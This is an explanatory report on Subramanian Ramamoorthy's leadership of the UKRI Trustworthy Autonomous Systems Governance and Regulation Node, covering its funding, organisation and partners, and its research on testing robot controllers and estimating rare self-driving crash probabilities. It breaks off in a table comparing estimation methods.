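# Subramanian Ramamoorthy and the UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Governance and Regulation Node

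## What was the Governance and Regulation Node, and what was Ramamoorthy's role in it?

Subramanian (Ram) Ramamoorthy is Professor of Robot Learning and Autonomy at the University of Edinburgh. In November 2020 he became lead researcher (principal investigator) of the UKRI Research Node on Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Governance and Regulation. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the British government's main research funder, paid the node to work out how regulators and developers could govern machines that make decisions with little human supervision. The node ran until 2024 with a budget of about £3.2 million and brought together researchers at six universities and twenty outside partners.

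### The programme around the node

The node was part of the £33 million Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) programme, which the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) ran on UKRI's behalf. At the launch, UKRI named six nodes and their lead universities: functionality (Bristol), resilience (York), trust (Heriot-Watt), verifiability (Leicester), security (Lancaster), and governance and regulation (Edinburgh). A hub at the University of Southampton coordinated them, with Nottingham and King's College London as partners. The hub's share of the funding was £12 million, according to the University of Nottingham's *Nottingham experts join drive to develop trustworthy autonomous systems*.

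Accounts of the programme differ on whether it had six nodes or seven. The University of Edinburgh's announcement of Ramamoorthy's project, *Edinburgh to lead £3.2 million project into the Governance and Regulation* (2020), counts seven, with responsibility as the extra theme. Seven were originally planned. *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub*, published by Horizon, a research institute at Nottingham, before UKRI had chosen any nodes, referred to "seven research nodes (to be awarded)". But UKRI launched six, and the University of Southampton's *Centre for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* also describes the hub as working with six. Responsibility was instead funded through a separate call, which UKRI (2021) opened in February 2021, offering up to £3 million for as many as four 30-month grants starting in January 2022.

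The funding figures fit this account. The £12 million for the hub, a little over £3 million for each of six nodes and £3 million for the responsibility grants add up to roughly the programme's total, which UKRI by then put at £33.7 million. The seventh node's budget seems to have gone to several smaller projects. Edinburgh also won funding for one of these, a grant of over £559,000 that was separate from the node's award. The University of Edinburgh's *Project to build trust in autonomous machines* describes the grant. The philosopher Shannon Vallor, who also worked on the node, spoke for the project at its launch.

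### Four terms

An autonomous system is a robot, vehicle or piece of decision software that can act with little or no human supervision. A simple example is a robot vacuum cleaner that finds its own way round the furniture. At the launch, UKRI's definition included anything, from an algorithm to a robot, that can make independent decisions and change its behaviour by learning. Ramamoorthy similarly said in the 2020 announcement that the programme covers "the full range of the application of AI in real systems", naming software that makes decisions in finance and medical diagnostics, conversational agents such as Alexa, home robots, self-driving cars and planes.

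A specification is a precise statement of what a system must do or must never do, written so that someone can check the system against it. "The oven must not run while its door is open" is a specification for a microwave. Assurance is the evidence and argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use. For a child's car seat, that means crash-test results and the reasoning that connects those few tests to real accidents. Certification is a formal decision by an authorised body that a system meets set requirements, as when a British garage passes a car in its yearly MOT roadworthiness test. A certifier judges the assurance, which has to show that the system meets some specification.

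### The missing pilot

The university's announcement uses aviation to explain the problem the node addresses. Most planes have an autopilot, the university wrote, yet much of the regulatory framework depends on a pilot who can anticipate all eventualities and take control at any time. Rules for other automated systems rest on the same assumption that a person is in charge and can step in. The university argued that as software takes over more of the decisions, existing frameworks for certification and assurance come under strain, and it becomes harder to determine who is liable or accountable when something goes wrong. Ramamoorthy's own quotes in the announcement are about the scope of the programme.

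A trained pilot at the controls simplifies the regulator's task, because the pilot handles whatever the autopilot's specification leaves out. Nobody has to write down what the autopilot should do in every conceivable situation, and its assurance can concentrate on a limited set of functions. After an accident, investigators can ask what the pilot saw and did. Without a pilot, or as the pilot does less and less, either the specification has to include the situations a pilot would have handled, or the assurance has to show that the software copes with situations nobody listed.

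The university's claim covers "much of" the framework, not all of it, and aviation authorities already set demanding requirements for flight software itself. The example is best read as a point about the whole safety argument for a flight, in which the human is one essential part. It does not imply that regulators take the software on trust.

The announcement describes a second difficulty, which is deciding what specifications should contain. When AI makes decisions in diagnosis or social care, the university wrote, people must ask whether those decisions are fair, unbiased and just. A screening system's fairness to two groups of patients is harder to measure than the distance between a car and a pedestrian, because reasonable people define fairness differently. The node therefore needed lawyers and ethicists as well as engineers.

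### How the node was organised

The University of Edinburgh's *Research* describes two ideas that guided the design. The first was to study governance across the whole life of a system, from design to deployment, because AI development is iterative and involves many parties. A single inspection at the end works much less well for a machine-learning system than for a product that stays the same afterwards, since developers may retrain the system next month, using data and components from other firms. The second was to understand how and why systems fail, in a broad sense of "fail", and to build tools that gather evidence of failure for regulators and developers. The project's full title ended with the words "Better Governance by Design", and the University of Edinburgh's *TAS Governance Node* adds that people should design systems together with the frameworks for governing them.

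The work fell into four pillars:

- legal and social studies;
- studies of responsibility, both qualitative and quantitative, together with causal modelling, which traces how one event in a system brings about another;
- computational tools, including formal methods (mathematical techniques for checking a system against its specification) and natural language processing;
- design ethnography, in which researchers observe how developers actually work, as a theme running across the other three.

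The researchers planned to demonstrate the results in three areas: mobility, such as drones that fly beyond their operator's line of sight; medical AI, such as software that helps with screening and diagnosis; and automated systems in social care. The drone case is similar to the autopilot example, except that the person who might step in cannot see the aircraft.

The work was planned in two phases. The team would spend 24 months developing its framework and tools on internal testbeds, then 18 months working with partners and regulators on full case studies, up to deployment or certification. Horizon's *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* lists a shorter certification process for a typical autonomous system among the effects the researchers hoped for, along with guidance and a modelling framework for regulators. These aims were ambitious for three and a half years, particularly in the second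 phase, because a research team cannot control how quickly regulators certify systems.

The node's member institutions disagree about when it ended, but the phases help to settle the date. The strongest evidence is the University of Edinburgh's research portal entry, *UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Node in Governance and Regulation*, which dates the project from 1 November 2020 to 30 April 2024 and marks it as finished. Those 42 months equal the two phases combined, and Aarhus University's *UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Node in Verifiability* gives the same length for a sister node. Horizon's end date is 20 April 2024, ten days earlier, which may be a typo.

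The other two end dates are harder to reconcile with the plan. *UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Node in Governance and Regulation*, from Design Informatics, a research group at Edinburgh, gives 30 April 2023, which would have left only six months for an 18-month phase. The year may be wrong. The University of Edinburgh's *Research projects within AIAI* (2024) gives 31 October 2024. An extension could explain that date, but the portal entry doesn't list one, and the AIAI list also gives the TAS programme five nodes, a number that no other source supports. This report therefore uses April 2024.

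The node's funding is less certain. In its announcement, the university gave a figure of £3.2 million in the headline and wrote below it that each node would receive "just over £3 million" from UKRI. The two figures are compatible, but neither is an audited total. The grant's reference number, EP/V026607/1, appears in Heriot-Watt University's *High-integrity software-intensive systems*.

Besides Edinburgh and Heriot-Watt, the universities were King's College London, Nottingham, Glasgow and Sussex. The outside partners included both regulators and companies subject to regulation. The Civil Aviation Authority, which regulates British aviation, took part through its Innovation Hub. Other partners included BAE Systems and Thales, which make aerospace and defence equipment; NVIDIA, which makes the chips on which much of AI runs; Microsoft; NASA's Ames research centre; and the National Physical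 Laboratory. Being listed as a partner is weak evidence of how much an organisation did. In the 2021 responsibility call, UKRI required a signed letter from each partner on how its involvement would improve the research. If the nodes worked under similar rules, the list reflects what partners promised at the start.

### Ramamoorthy's part

A principal investigator leads the application for a grant and then answers to the funder for the project. In UKRI's 2021 call, for example, the principal investigator replied in writing to the expert reviewers and then, with up to two colleagues, defended the proposal before an interview panel. Once a project is funded, the principal investigator is responsible for its overall scientific direction, budget and reporting, while co-investigators run their own parts of the research.

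UKRI named Ramamoorthy as the node's leader at the launch, and the portal entry lists Ramamoorthy as principal investigator, with five Edinburgh co-investigators. Ramamoorthy's profile on the University of Edinburgh's research portal describes the job this way: "I lead multi-university activities at the national level".

Others led much of the node's research. Hana Chockler, a computer scientist, headed the pillar on responsibility and causal modelling, according to King's College London's *King's expertise in causal reasoning furthering research in Trusted Autonomous Systems* (2020). Chockler aimed to make responsibility for an outcome measurable and computable, so that regulators could predict the effect of a change in the rules. Burkhard Schafer and Lachlan Urquhart of Edinburgh Law School led the legal and social research, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Trustworthy Autonomous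 Systems Governance and Regulation*. Vallor was to develop a framework connecting the moral, legal, professional and organisational senses of responsibility. Ramamoorthy had a small part in this work. The University of Edinburgh's *EFI to fund PhD studentship for £3.2m project on Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* names Ramamoorthy as second supervisor, behind Vallor, of a doctoral project on the framework.

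The University of Edinburgh's *Previous Seminars* lists 21 talks in the node's seminar series, 14 of them by university researchers. Jane Fenn of BAE Systems spoke on how aerospace standards and regulation have evolved, and Colin O'Halloran of the software firm D-RisQ spoke on verifying safety-critical aerospace software. Peter Davies of Thales discussed where simulators are useful and where they are not. Andre Burgess of the National Physical Laboratory presented a framework for assuring autonomous ships. Robin Bloomfield of Adelard, a safety consultancy that has advised regulators, talked about the impact of machine learning on regulation.

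The organisers also invited people with doubts about how well anyone can establish that a self-driving car is safe. Jack Stilgoe of University College London, who studies the politics of new technology, made that question the title of a talk. Lorenzo Strigini of City, University of London, discussed the difficulty of predicting a vehicle's safety probabilistically, which is directly relevant to the testing methods Ramamoorthy's group went on to develop. No speaker on the list came from a regulator, although the Civil Aviation Authority was a partner. Regulators may well have taken part in other ways, but the speakers in the public series were mostly academics and suppliers.

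Ramamoorthy had other jobs throughout the grant. Ramamoorthy directed Edinburgh's Institute of Perception, Action and Behaviour from 2020 to 2024. The Edinburgh Centre for Robotics' *Prof. Subramanian Ramamoorthy* also lists a seat on that centre's executive committee and a fellowship at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. Ramamoorthy was a vice president of the self-driving car company Five until the end of December 2020, two months into the grant, and then its scientific adviser until 2023. Five was not among the node's listed partners.

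Since then Ramamoorthy's work has moved towards machines that assist people. Ramamoorthy directs the new Centre for AI in Assistive Autonomy, which is funded by a £6 million UKRI fellowship, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Prof. Ram Ramamoorthy to lead new Centre for AI for Assistive Autonomy*. Ramamoorthy is also the first permanent director of the university's Generative AI Laboratory, which three interim co-directors had run for a year. Ramamoorthy held both posts in April 2026, when the university's *Two Informatics academics elected Fellows of the Royal Society of Edinburgh* announced Ramamoorthy's election to Scotland's national academy.

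## How did research on robot learning and self-driving cars shape the node's technical approach?

When he came to the node, Ramamoorthy had spent thirteen years at Edinburgh working on robots that learn and must act in situations their designers did not foresee. Robohub's first-person profile, *Subramanian Ramamoorthy*, describes the aim as enabling robots "to cope with the uncertain and the unknown". The Centre for AI in Assistive Autonomy's *Subramanian Ramamoorthy* describes a progression from algorithms for movement, prediction and planning to "explainability, trustworthiness and governance of autonomous systems". A robot that adapts is useful because its designers don't have to work out every response in advance, but this also means they can't tell a regulator exactly what it will do.

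### From copying people to obeying written rules

*Bayesian Policy Reuse* (2015), which Ramamoorthy co-wrote, is typical of the earlier research. It describes how an agent can handle a new task when it has no time to learn it from scratch. The agent chooses from a library of policies (learned ways of behaving) based on what it observes. The method does not require anyone to specify what the agent must never do.

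By 2019 Ramamoorthy was working on specifications. In *Using Causal Analysis to Learn Specifications from Task Demonstrations*, Angelov, Hristov and Ramamoorthy (2019) wanted a robot to work out a teacher's unstated rules, such as keeping away from fragile objects, by comparing good demonstrations with bad ones, so that people wouldn't have to write the rules by hand. But not every regularity in a teacher's behaviour is a requirement, since a teacher might happen to pass every vase on the left without meaning to forbid passing on the right.

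A year later Ramamoorthy took the opposite approach with Craig Innes, another informatics researcher at Edinburgh. In *Elaborating on Learned Demonstrations with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2020) let the teacher add written rules to a demonstration, arguing that some rules are easy to state but would take an enormous number of examples to show. In one experiment, an operator steered a two-armed PR-2 robot to pour rubber ducks from a cup into a container, but kept tipping the cup too early. The researchers then added the rule "Don't tip the cup until you are close to the container".

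They wrote the rule in linear temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until", and turned it into a penalty that training reduces towards zero. The penalty fell from 0.0833 to 0.0038, while the measure of how far the robot strayed from the demonstration rose from 0.0033 to 0.0293. The robot brought the cup close to the container sooner, so that the ban on tipping no longer applied, rather than simply holding the cup upright for longer. This was a good way to pour the ducks, but the same kind of solution could be unwelcome with a different rule.

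A penalty of exactly zero would have guaranteed that the robot obeyed the rule, but only in the situations used in training. The researchers therefore had an algorithm search for small changes to each situation that would make the robot break the rule, and trained it on the changed situations too. On 20 unseen cases in a simpler, two-dimensional version of the problem, this reduced violations slightly for most rules and greatly for one, but didn't eliminate them. A robot trained to follow a rule may still break it, so someone has to check its behaviour after training.

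### Why test when you could prove?

The most rigorous check is a mathematical proof that the robot satisfies its specification everywhere it might operate. Such a proof normally needs a tractable model of both the controller and its surroundings. A learned controller is a black-box component, so its developers may know every number in the neural network and still lack a description simple enough to reason from. The surroundings can be just as hard to model exactly because of friction and slipping objects. Proof is sometimes possible for small networks and narrow properties, but a developer can't count on it for a whole robot.

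Testing every case isn't practical either. Six conditions with ten possible values each give a million combinations, which would take almost two years to test at one minute each. A developer has to specify which environments the robot should be able to handle, then choose a few tests.

Innes and Ramamoorthy (2020) built ProbRobScene, a language for describing how objects are arranged in a scene. A user writes, for example, that a cube is on a tray and the tray is in front of a robot, and the software generates scenes that fit. It works out the region of space that each description allows and picks points inside it. In one experiment it discarded no scenes, whereas placing objects at random and rejecting scenes that didn't fit the description discarded about 213 for every one kept. ProbRobScene can still produce collisions that force it to try again.

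The researchers used the language to test two simulated arms that pass a cube across a table. The arms succeeded in 74 of 100 scenes. In 13 the camera could not see the cube properly, in eight the software found no path for the arm, and in five the cube lay against the edge of its tray and the gripper got a poor hold. This breakdown is more useful than the total because each kind of failure needs a different repair. The success rate also depends on how the researchers sampled the scenes, so it would be the same in a factory only if the factory produced the same mix.

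Random scenes also tend to bunch together and leave gaps. In *Automatic Synthesis of Experiment Designs from Probabilistic Environment Specifications*, Innes, Kamaras and colleagues (2021) extended ProbRobScene to spread tests evenly, so that a region making up a tenth of the possibilities gets about a tenth of the tests. Mathematicians already had ways to do this when the possibilities form a simple cube, but a robot's environments form a less regular shape, because the position of an object on a tray depends on the tray's position, which in turn depends on the table's. The new method stretches an even pattern to fit that shape. It gave better coverage than random choice for all four numbers of tests the team tried, from 10 to 100, but the calculation becomes very slow as the number of conditions grows.

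The acknowledgements in these papers show how funding for the research moved from the Alan Turing Institute's project on safe AI for surgical assistance to the node. The Turing project funded the pouring research and ProbRobScene, which appeared in November 2020, the month the node began. The July 2021 paper acknowledges both the project and the node. Its proposed next step was to choose each test based on earlier results, and the node funded that work.

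### Five and the London trials

Ramamoorthy was meanwhile working on a harder version of the problem in industry. According to the Robohub profile, Ramamoorthy "helped build and direct an engineering organisation" for self-driving technology at Five, then usually called FiveAI. Five led StreetWise, a consortium with the insurer Direct Line Group and the Transport Research Laboratory (TRL). UKRI funded StreetWise and later the node.

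In August 2018, up to ten FiveAI cars began collecting data in the London boroughs of Croydon and Bromley, with people at the wheel and no autonomous technology in use, according to Croydon Council's *FiveAI vehicles begin data gathering in Croydon to prepare for autonomous driving* (2018). The self-driving trials followed in October and November 2019. Highways Magazine's *FiveAI launches UK's "largest self-driving car trial on public roads"* (2019) describes a fixed 19 km route and a pool of more than 100 invited volunteers.

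A trained safety driver sat behind the wheel throughout the trials, according to Computer Weekly's *StreetWise gets into gear with London driverless car trials* (2019). The node later set out to deal with the absence of such a driver. Two months on one route could show that the software worked in real traffic, but not how safe it would be without the driver. Much of the research was about passengers, including whether they would trust such a service and pay for it.

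StreetWise had much in common with the node's later plans. Computer Weekly reported that a crucial part of the company's work was finding out where self-driving systems fail and how to assure their safety at reasonable cost. TRL was preparing the safety case and building a database of scenarios for simulated tests. According to Ramamoorthy's profile, unspecified ideas from the group's research were used in the trials on public roads and in a platform for developing self-driving cars and assuring their safety.

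*Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack* (2022), which Ramamoorthy co-wrote, gives a better view of Five's thinking. The paper calls for going beyond measures such as miles between disengagements, the distance a car covers before a human has to take over. That figure depends heavily on the route and the safety driver's caution. Five's alternative was to build safety into the design, with planning that is safe by construction and predictions of other road users that engineers can interpret and verify. The company also modelled errors in the car's sensing system, a subject the node took up later. The paper came out almost two years into the grant, so work at Edinburgh may have influenced Five as well as the reverse.

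### Putting a number on obedience

To learn from a test, a developer needs to know more than whether the robot passed. Signal Temporal Logic (STL) is a formal language for rules about quantities that change over time, and it comes with ways of measuring how well a run obeyed them. Take the rule that a car must never come closer than 2 metres to the car in front. Suppose a test records gaps of 6, 3.5 and 1.6 metres. Subtracting 2 from each gives margins of 4, 1.5 and −0.4. The robustness score is the smallest margin:

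min(6 − 2, 3.5 − 2, 1.6 − 2) = −0.4

The negative sign means that the car broke the rule, and the number shows that it did so by 40 centimetres. A closest gap of 2.1 metres would have scored 0.1, a narrow pass. For a rule that something must happen eventually, such as reaching a target, the score is the largest margin, because the rule only has to be met once.

The smallest margin reflects only the worst moment. A car that stayed 1.6 metres behind for the whole test would also score −0.4. *Automated Testing with Temporal Logic Specifications for Robotic Controllers* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2021), part of the node's research on adaptive testing, uses a smoother score that reflects the whole run. When a run breaks an "always" rule, the score is the average of the violations over all the time steps, with steps that obey the rule counted as zero. Leaving aside a rescaling of the units, the example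 above would score −0.4 ÷ 3, or about −0.13, while the car that stayed too close throughout would still score −0.4. A positive score still means that the run obeyed the rule.

### Choosing the next test

Evenly spread tests can waste effort. If a robot arm handles every cube in the middle of the table easily, the twentieth test there adds almost nothing, while a few centimetres near the edge may separate success from failure. Innes and Ramamoorthy therefore let the results so far decide where to test next:

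1. Run 50 evenly spread tests in a simulator and calculate the robustness score of each.
2. Fit a surrogate model to the scores. Theirs was a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts the score at any untested point and also estimates how uncertain the prediction is.
3. For a large set of possible tests, estimate how much the surrogate would gain from each one.
4. Run the most promising test, refit the surrogate with the new score, and repeat until the budget runs out.

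The third step relies on a formula from earlier work on surrogate models:

expected error = α × (estimated squared error) + (1 − α) × (uncertainty)

The Gaussian process supplies the uncertainty, which is generally high far from any earlier test. The error is harder to get, because nobody can measure it without running the test. The researchers estimate it by leaving out one old test, refitting the surrogate to the rest and checking how badly it predicts the missing score. They then give each untested point the error of the nearest tested one, which they call "a strong assumption". It works when the score changes gradually, but can fail badly where the score drops suddenly.

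The weight α changes after every test. If the last result was further from the prediction than the formula had estimated, α shifts the next choice towards places where the surrogate has been wrong. If the formula overestimated the error, α shifts the choice towards places where there is little data.

Innes and Ramamoorthy compared this method with random tests and evenly spread tests on three simulated robot-arm tasks, using budgets of 10 to 200 tests. They judged each surrogate by its average error at 1,000 check points spread across the possible conditions.

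| Task | What varied | Rule | Adaptive compared with evenly spread tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | Position of a cube on a table | Get within 5 cm of the cube inside 1 second | No real difference at 10 to 30 tests; better at most larger budgets |
| Pick-and-place | Mass of the cube, from 20 to 70 g | Once you grasp the cube, don't drop it before the target | About equal |
| Sliding a puck | Position of the target | Get the puck to the target and keep it there | Behind until 50 to 60 tests, then better |

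The reaching task suited the method best. The arm could reach most of the table except the far edges and a small area near its base, so the reachable positions formed an arc. With 50 tests, the adaptive surrogate reproduced the arc, while the other two did not. With 10 to 30 tests, it had too little data to guide the choice of where to test next.

The cube's mass caused more trouble. Light cubes were easy and the heaviest were impossible, but for masses in between, the score rose and fell sharply as the cube slipped from the gripper at different points. The surrogate assumes that the score varies about as much across the whole range, which was wrong here. Adaptive and evenly spread tests both still worked better than random ones.

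For the puck, the researchers took a controller that someone else had trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) and reduced the table's friction from 0.1 to 0.06, making it more slippery than any surface the controller had trained on. The surrogate predicted failure on the far side of the table, where the arm knocked the puck off the edge. It also showed a small area of failure in one corner, which surprised the researchers. There the arm hit the puck too hard and couldn't get behind it in time to correct the shot. This result probably best shows the method's value, because a developer could retrain the controller on exactly those targets.

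Innes and Ramamoorthy reasonably argue for limiting the number of tests, even for a controller trained in thousands of simulations, because developers often move from a simulator to a real robot for testing, where each trial takes time and someone has to reset the equipment. However, they ran all their own tests in simulation.

The claim in the paper's introduction that the method "consistently outperforms" both alternatives is stronger than the results support. In the conclusion, the claim of consistency is limited to the comparison with random tests. The budget also seems to exclude the 50 starting tests, and it is unclear whether the other two methods were given them too. The experiments varied only one or two conditions at a time, far fewer than a car faces on the road. A surrogate with a low average error can still miss a small, dangerous region. Even a perfect map of failures would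 not give the chance of a crash, which also depends on how often each condition occurs. Rare-event estimation became a separate line of work.

### How much of this was Ramamoorthy's influence?

There is good evidence that Ramamoorthy influenced the node's testing research, though it comes from the papers and not from any account of who decided what. The ideas develop fairly directly from the pouring robot, through ProbRobScene and evenly spread tests, to adaptive tests, and Ramamoorthy and Innes are authors at every step. But Angelov and colleagues were already working on specifications in 2019 without Innes, so Ramamoorthy's interest doesn't depend on that one collaboration. Five is weaker evidence, because although it gave Ramamoorthy direct experience of the problem, the 2021 experiments involved robot arms and the paper doesn't connect the method to the company.

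Innes is the first author of all four papers in that line. In robotics the first author has usually done most of the work, and the head of the group often comes last. Ramamoorthy may therefore have set the general direction while Innes developed much of the method, but author order doesn't prove this. The group also took STL, the averaging score and the formula for choosing tests from other researchers, as Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge. According to Innes and colleagues, VerifAI, a toolkit from another group, already let users spread tests more evenly if they set up the sampling by hand. A different leader with a background in robot testing might well have taken the node in a similar direction.

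The node also drew on formal modelling, through a research programme brought by Andrew Ireland, a co-investigator at Heriot-Watt. The university lists "anticipating accidents" by combining informal, formal and simulation-based techniques among its aims. Innes, Ireland and colleagues applied this combination in *Anticipating Accidents through Reasoned Simulation* (2023), which the node funded. Their example was a car that should lock its doors when it moves and unlock them when it stops, using a controller that detects movement from the wheels. A logical proof showed that the design worked, provided that the wheels turn whenever the car moves.

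The team then removed that assumption and found that the logic allowed a car to be moving with its wheels still and its doors unlocked. They used a driving simulator to find a realistic cause, a skid on a road that suddenly becomes slippery. They had to translate the logic into simulator settings by hand, and they describe the work as a proof of concept. Their method starts from a designer's assumptions rather than from the test scores used by the adaptive method, and it can point to a dangerous case before anyone has run a test. Ireland, Innes and colleagues presented *Anticipating Accidents through Reasoned Simulation* at a safety symposium in February 2023, and a second version followed in July.

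## How can testers estimate the chance of a crash too rare to observe?

A tester with enough freedom can make any driver, human or machine, crash in a simulator. A developer can learn what to repair from a recording of one crash, but a regulator deciding whether to allow the car on the road also has to know how often such crashes will happen. The recording could look the same whether the car fails in one emergency stop in a million or one in a thousand. A fleet of 10,000 cars that each make 100 emergency stops a year would have about one such crash a year at the first rate and about a thousand at the second.

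Simulating emergency stops and counting the crashes is impractical when crashes are very rare. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022) give an example in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*. A camera-based detector spots an obstacle in 99% of frames, and the car crashes only if the detector misses it for a whole second, or 20 frames in a row. If the misses are independent, the probability of a crash is 0.01^20, or 10^-40, so a tester would need about 10^40 runs to expect a single crash.

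Much commoner failures are out of reach too. For N runs and a true probability μ, the typical error of a simple count, as a fraction of μ, is roughly:

relative error ≈ 1 / √(N × μ)

A tester needs about 10^10 runs to measure the probability of a one-in-a-million event to within 1%. Even after 10,000 runs without a crash, the true crash rate could be as high as 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95% confidence level.

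### Copying the detector's mistakes

Another weakness of simulators is that their images don't look real. A detector trained on photographs may fail on computer-drawn traffic in ways it never would on the road, or fail on the road in ways it never would in simulation. Innes and Ramamoorthy argue that realistic images may be unnecessary, as long as the simulated detector makes mistakes in the same situations as the real one.

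They therefore left out the images and used a perception error model. This surrogate model takes a few facts about the scene, such as a car's distance and how much of it is hidden, and gives the probability that the real detector would spot it. Other groups, including Five, had already modelled sensing errors, usually to avoid having to render images.

The detector in the 2022 experiment was YOLOv3, a neural network trained on a public set of traffic photographs called KITTI. The researchers compared its output with the labels on the photographs to record whether it had found or missed each of 37,498 obstacles. They then trained a small neural network to predict the outcome from 14 numbers describing the obstacle's type, position, angle and visibility. This error model was a useful but rough approximation of the detector. Given one obstacle that the detector had found and one that it had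 missed, the model assigned the found one a higher probability of detection about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Making crashes common and correcting for it

Once the detector is a set of probabilities, a tester can change them. Importance sampling means simulating a world in which the detector misses far more often, so that crashes are common, and then giving each crash a weight that corrects for the change:

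estimated crash probability = (1/N) × Σ cᵢ × (pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here N is the number of runs, and cᵢ is 1 if run i ended in a crash and 0 if it didn't. The detector's hits and misses in that run have probability pᵢ under the error model and qᵢ in the altered world. Each is the product of the probabilities for the individual frames. The tester adds up the crashes, giving each one less weight the more the altered world raised its probability, and divides by N.

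If a detector misses 1% of frames and a crash needs only three misses in a row, the true probability of a crash is one in a million. If the tester raises the miss rate to 50%, about 125 of every 1,000 runs will crash. Each crash has a weight of (0.01 / 0.5)³, or 0.000008, so the estimated probability is 125 × 0.000008 / 1,000, which is also one in a million.

In this example every crash has the same weight. A longer scene can end in a crash in many ways, some much more likely than others, and the altered world has to produce the likely ones. Innes and Ramamoorthy used a second neural network to set the detection rate at each moment, based on the distance between the two cars. They trained it in ten stages of 100 runs. Early stages might include no crashes, so at each stage they trained it on the most dangerous runs so far, ranked by robustness score, and the threshold for selecting runs moved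 closer to a real crash.

A few runs could still have such large weights that the network learned only from them. So during learning, the researchers raised every weight to the power 0.1, which turns a ratio of ten billion to one into ten to one. They used the full weights for the final estimate.

### The braking test

The researchers ran the test in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. One car follows 15 metres behind another at 70 km/h until the front car brakes abruptly. The following car makes an emergency stop if its detector reports an obstacle within 10 metres. The researchers counted any gap below 2 metres as a crash.

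| Method | Crashes | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | 0 of 10,000 | 0 |
| Flat 50% detection rate | 77 of 100 | 2.6 × 10^-48 |
| Flat 50% detection rate, more runs | 748 of 1,000 | 4.8 × 10^-44 |
| Adaptive importance sampling | 52 of 100 | 5.0 × 10^-15 |

The flat 50% rate produced the most crashes but a useless estimate. It made the detector miss the other car half the time, even when the car was too far away for a miss to matter. Each run lasted 100 time steps, and with a true miss rate of 1%, a run containing 50 misses has a weight of about 10^-70. Most of the real risk comes from crashes with few needless misses, which the flat rate almost never produces.

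The adaptive network barely interfered with the detector at safe distances, where the detector still spotted the car at least 98% of the time, and lowered the detection rate as the gap closed. Under the error model, the crashes it produced were about 10^69 times more likely than those produced by the flat rate. It needed about 1,200 simulations, including those used for learning.

Nobody can check the estimate of 5.0 × 10^-15 against the true value, because finding that value would take too many plain simulations. Innes and Ramamoorthy instead judged the method by how many of its runs crashed and how likely those crashes were. The standard error over ten repetitions was 3.8 × 10^-15, about three-quarters of the estimate. Two other ways of calculating the robustness score gave 2.0 × 10^-15 and 6.8 × 10^-15. That agreement is mildly encouraging, but all three estimates depend on the same error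 model.

The error model is the larger worry. Innes and Ramamoorthy assume that it is well calibrated, meaning that when it gives a 1% chance of a miss, the real detector misses about 1% of the time. Small errors grow quickly when a method multiplies probabilities. If the true miss rate is 2% where the model gives 1%, then 20 misses in a row are about a million (2^20) times more likely than the method estimates. The researchers also acknowledge that their 14 numbers leave out weather, time of day and reflections from the road, and that the model can't produce false detections, which could make a car brake hard for an obstacle that isn't there and be hit from behind.

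Multiplying the miss rates of individual frames also understates the risk if misses come in runs. This is an inference from the formula, not a finding of the paper, but the effect could be large. Suppose the detector never recognises one car in a thousand, perhaps because of its colour, and misses the rest in 0.9% of frames. Its overall miss rate is still about 1%, but the chance of 20 misses in a row is about one in a thousand instead of 10^-40.

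Carmaker staff interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026) reported seeing detectors miss pedestrians partly or entirely because their clothes blended into the background. Such a pedestrian is likely to be just as hard to see in the next frame. A perception error model could include clothing colour, but only if someone recorded it.

### Splitting a rare event into likelier steps

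In 2022 Innes and Ramamoorthy had considered another technique, multilevel splitting, and judged the existing versions too slow for a realistic simulator. They returned to it two years later. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2024), in *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations*, use a version that restarts runs partway through:

1. Simulate 250 runs and calculate a robustness score for each.
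2. Discard the 25 safest runs.
3. Replace each one with a copy of a surviving run, up to the moment when that run became more dangerous than the cut-off. Simulate the rest again with fresh detector errors.
4. Repeat until the cut-off reaches the point at which a run breaks the rule.

Each round keeps 90% of the runs, so the estimate is the share of the final runs that break the rule, multiplied by 0.9 once for each round.

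If a tester keeps the worst half of the runs at each step, and all the runs left after 13 steps are crashes, the estimated chance of a crash is 0.5^13, or about 1 in 8,000. Each step involves only an event with a probability of one half. A crash ten times rarer needs only three or four more steps, whereas plain counting needs ten times as many runs.

Splitting avoids the main weakness of importance sampling because it doesn't have to learn an altered world or correct the results with weights that could be wrong. The detector errs at the rate given by the error model throughout. The estimate is also guaranteed to approach the true crash probability for the simulated system as the number of runs grows, which isn't true of a learned sampler. To save time, the researchers store the robustness score of each partial run and update it as the simulation advances.

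They tested splitting on a four-second motorway lane change, with a stationary obstacle ahead and two other vehicles changing lanes. The car's system was more complete than the one in the braking test, with a laser-based detector, software that tracks other vehicles, and a controller that plans ahead. The error model now also predicted how far the detector would misplace an obstacle it had found. The four rules came from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, an international treaty, and breaking one doesn't necessarily mean a crash. The failures were also common enough that 100,000 plain runs could provide reference values.

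| Rule | Reference | Plain, 250 runs | Fixed importance sampling | Adaptive importance sampling | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 9.1 × 10^-3 | 1.2 × 10^-2 | 1.4 × 10^-8 | 7.1 × 10^-6 | 8.8 × 10^-3 |
| Don't brake unnecessarily | 2.0 × 10^-3 | 0 | 2.8 × 10^-8 | 7.6 × 10^-22 | 1.5 × 10^-3 |
| Don't hold up traffic | 3.6 × 10^-3 | 0 | 2.0 × 10^-8 | 4.4 × 10^-18 | 4.7 × 10^-3 |
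| Don't drive faster than traffic on the left | 4.8 × 10^-5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 × 10^-4 |

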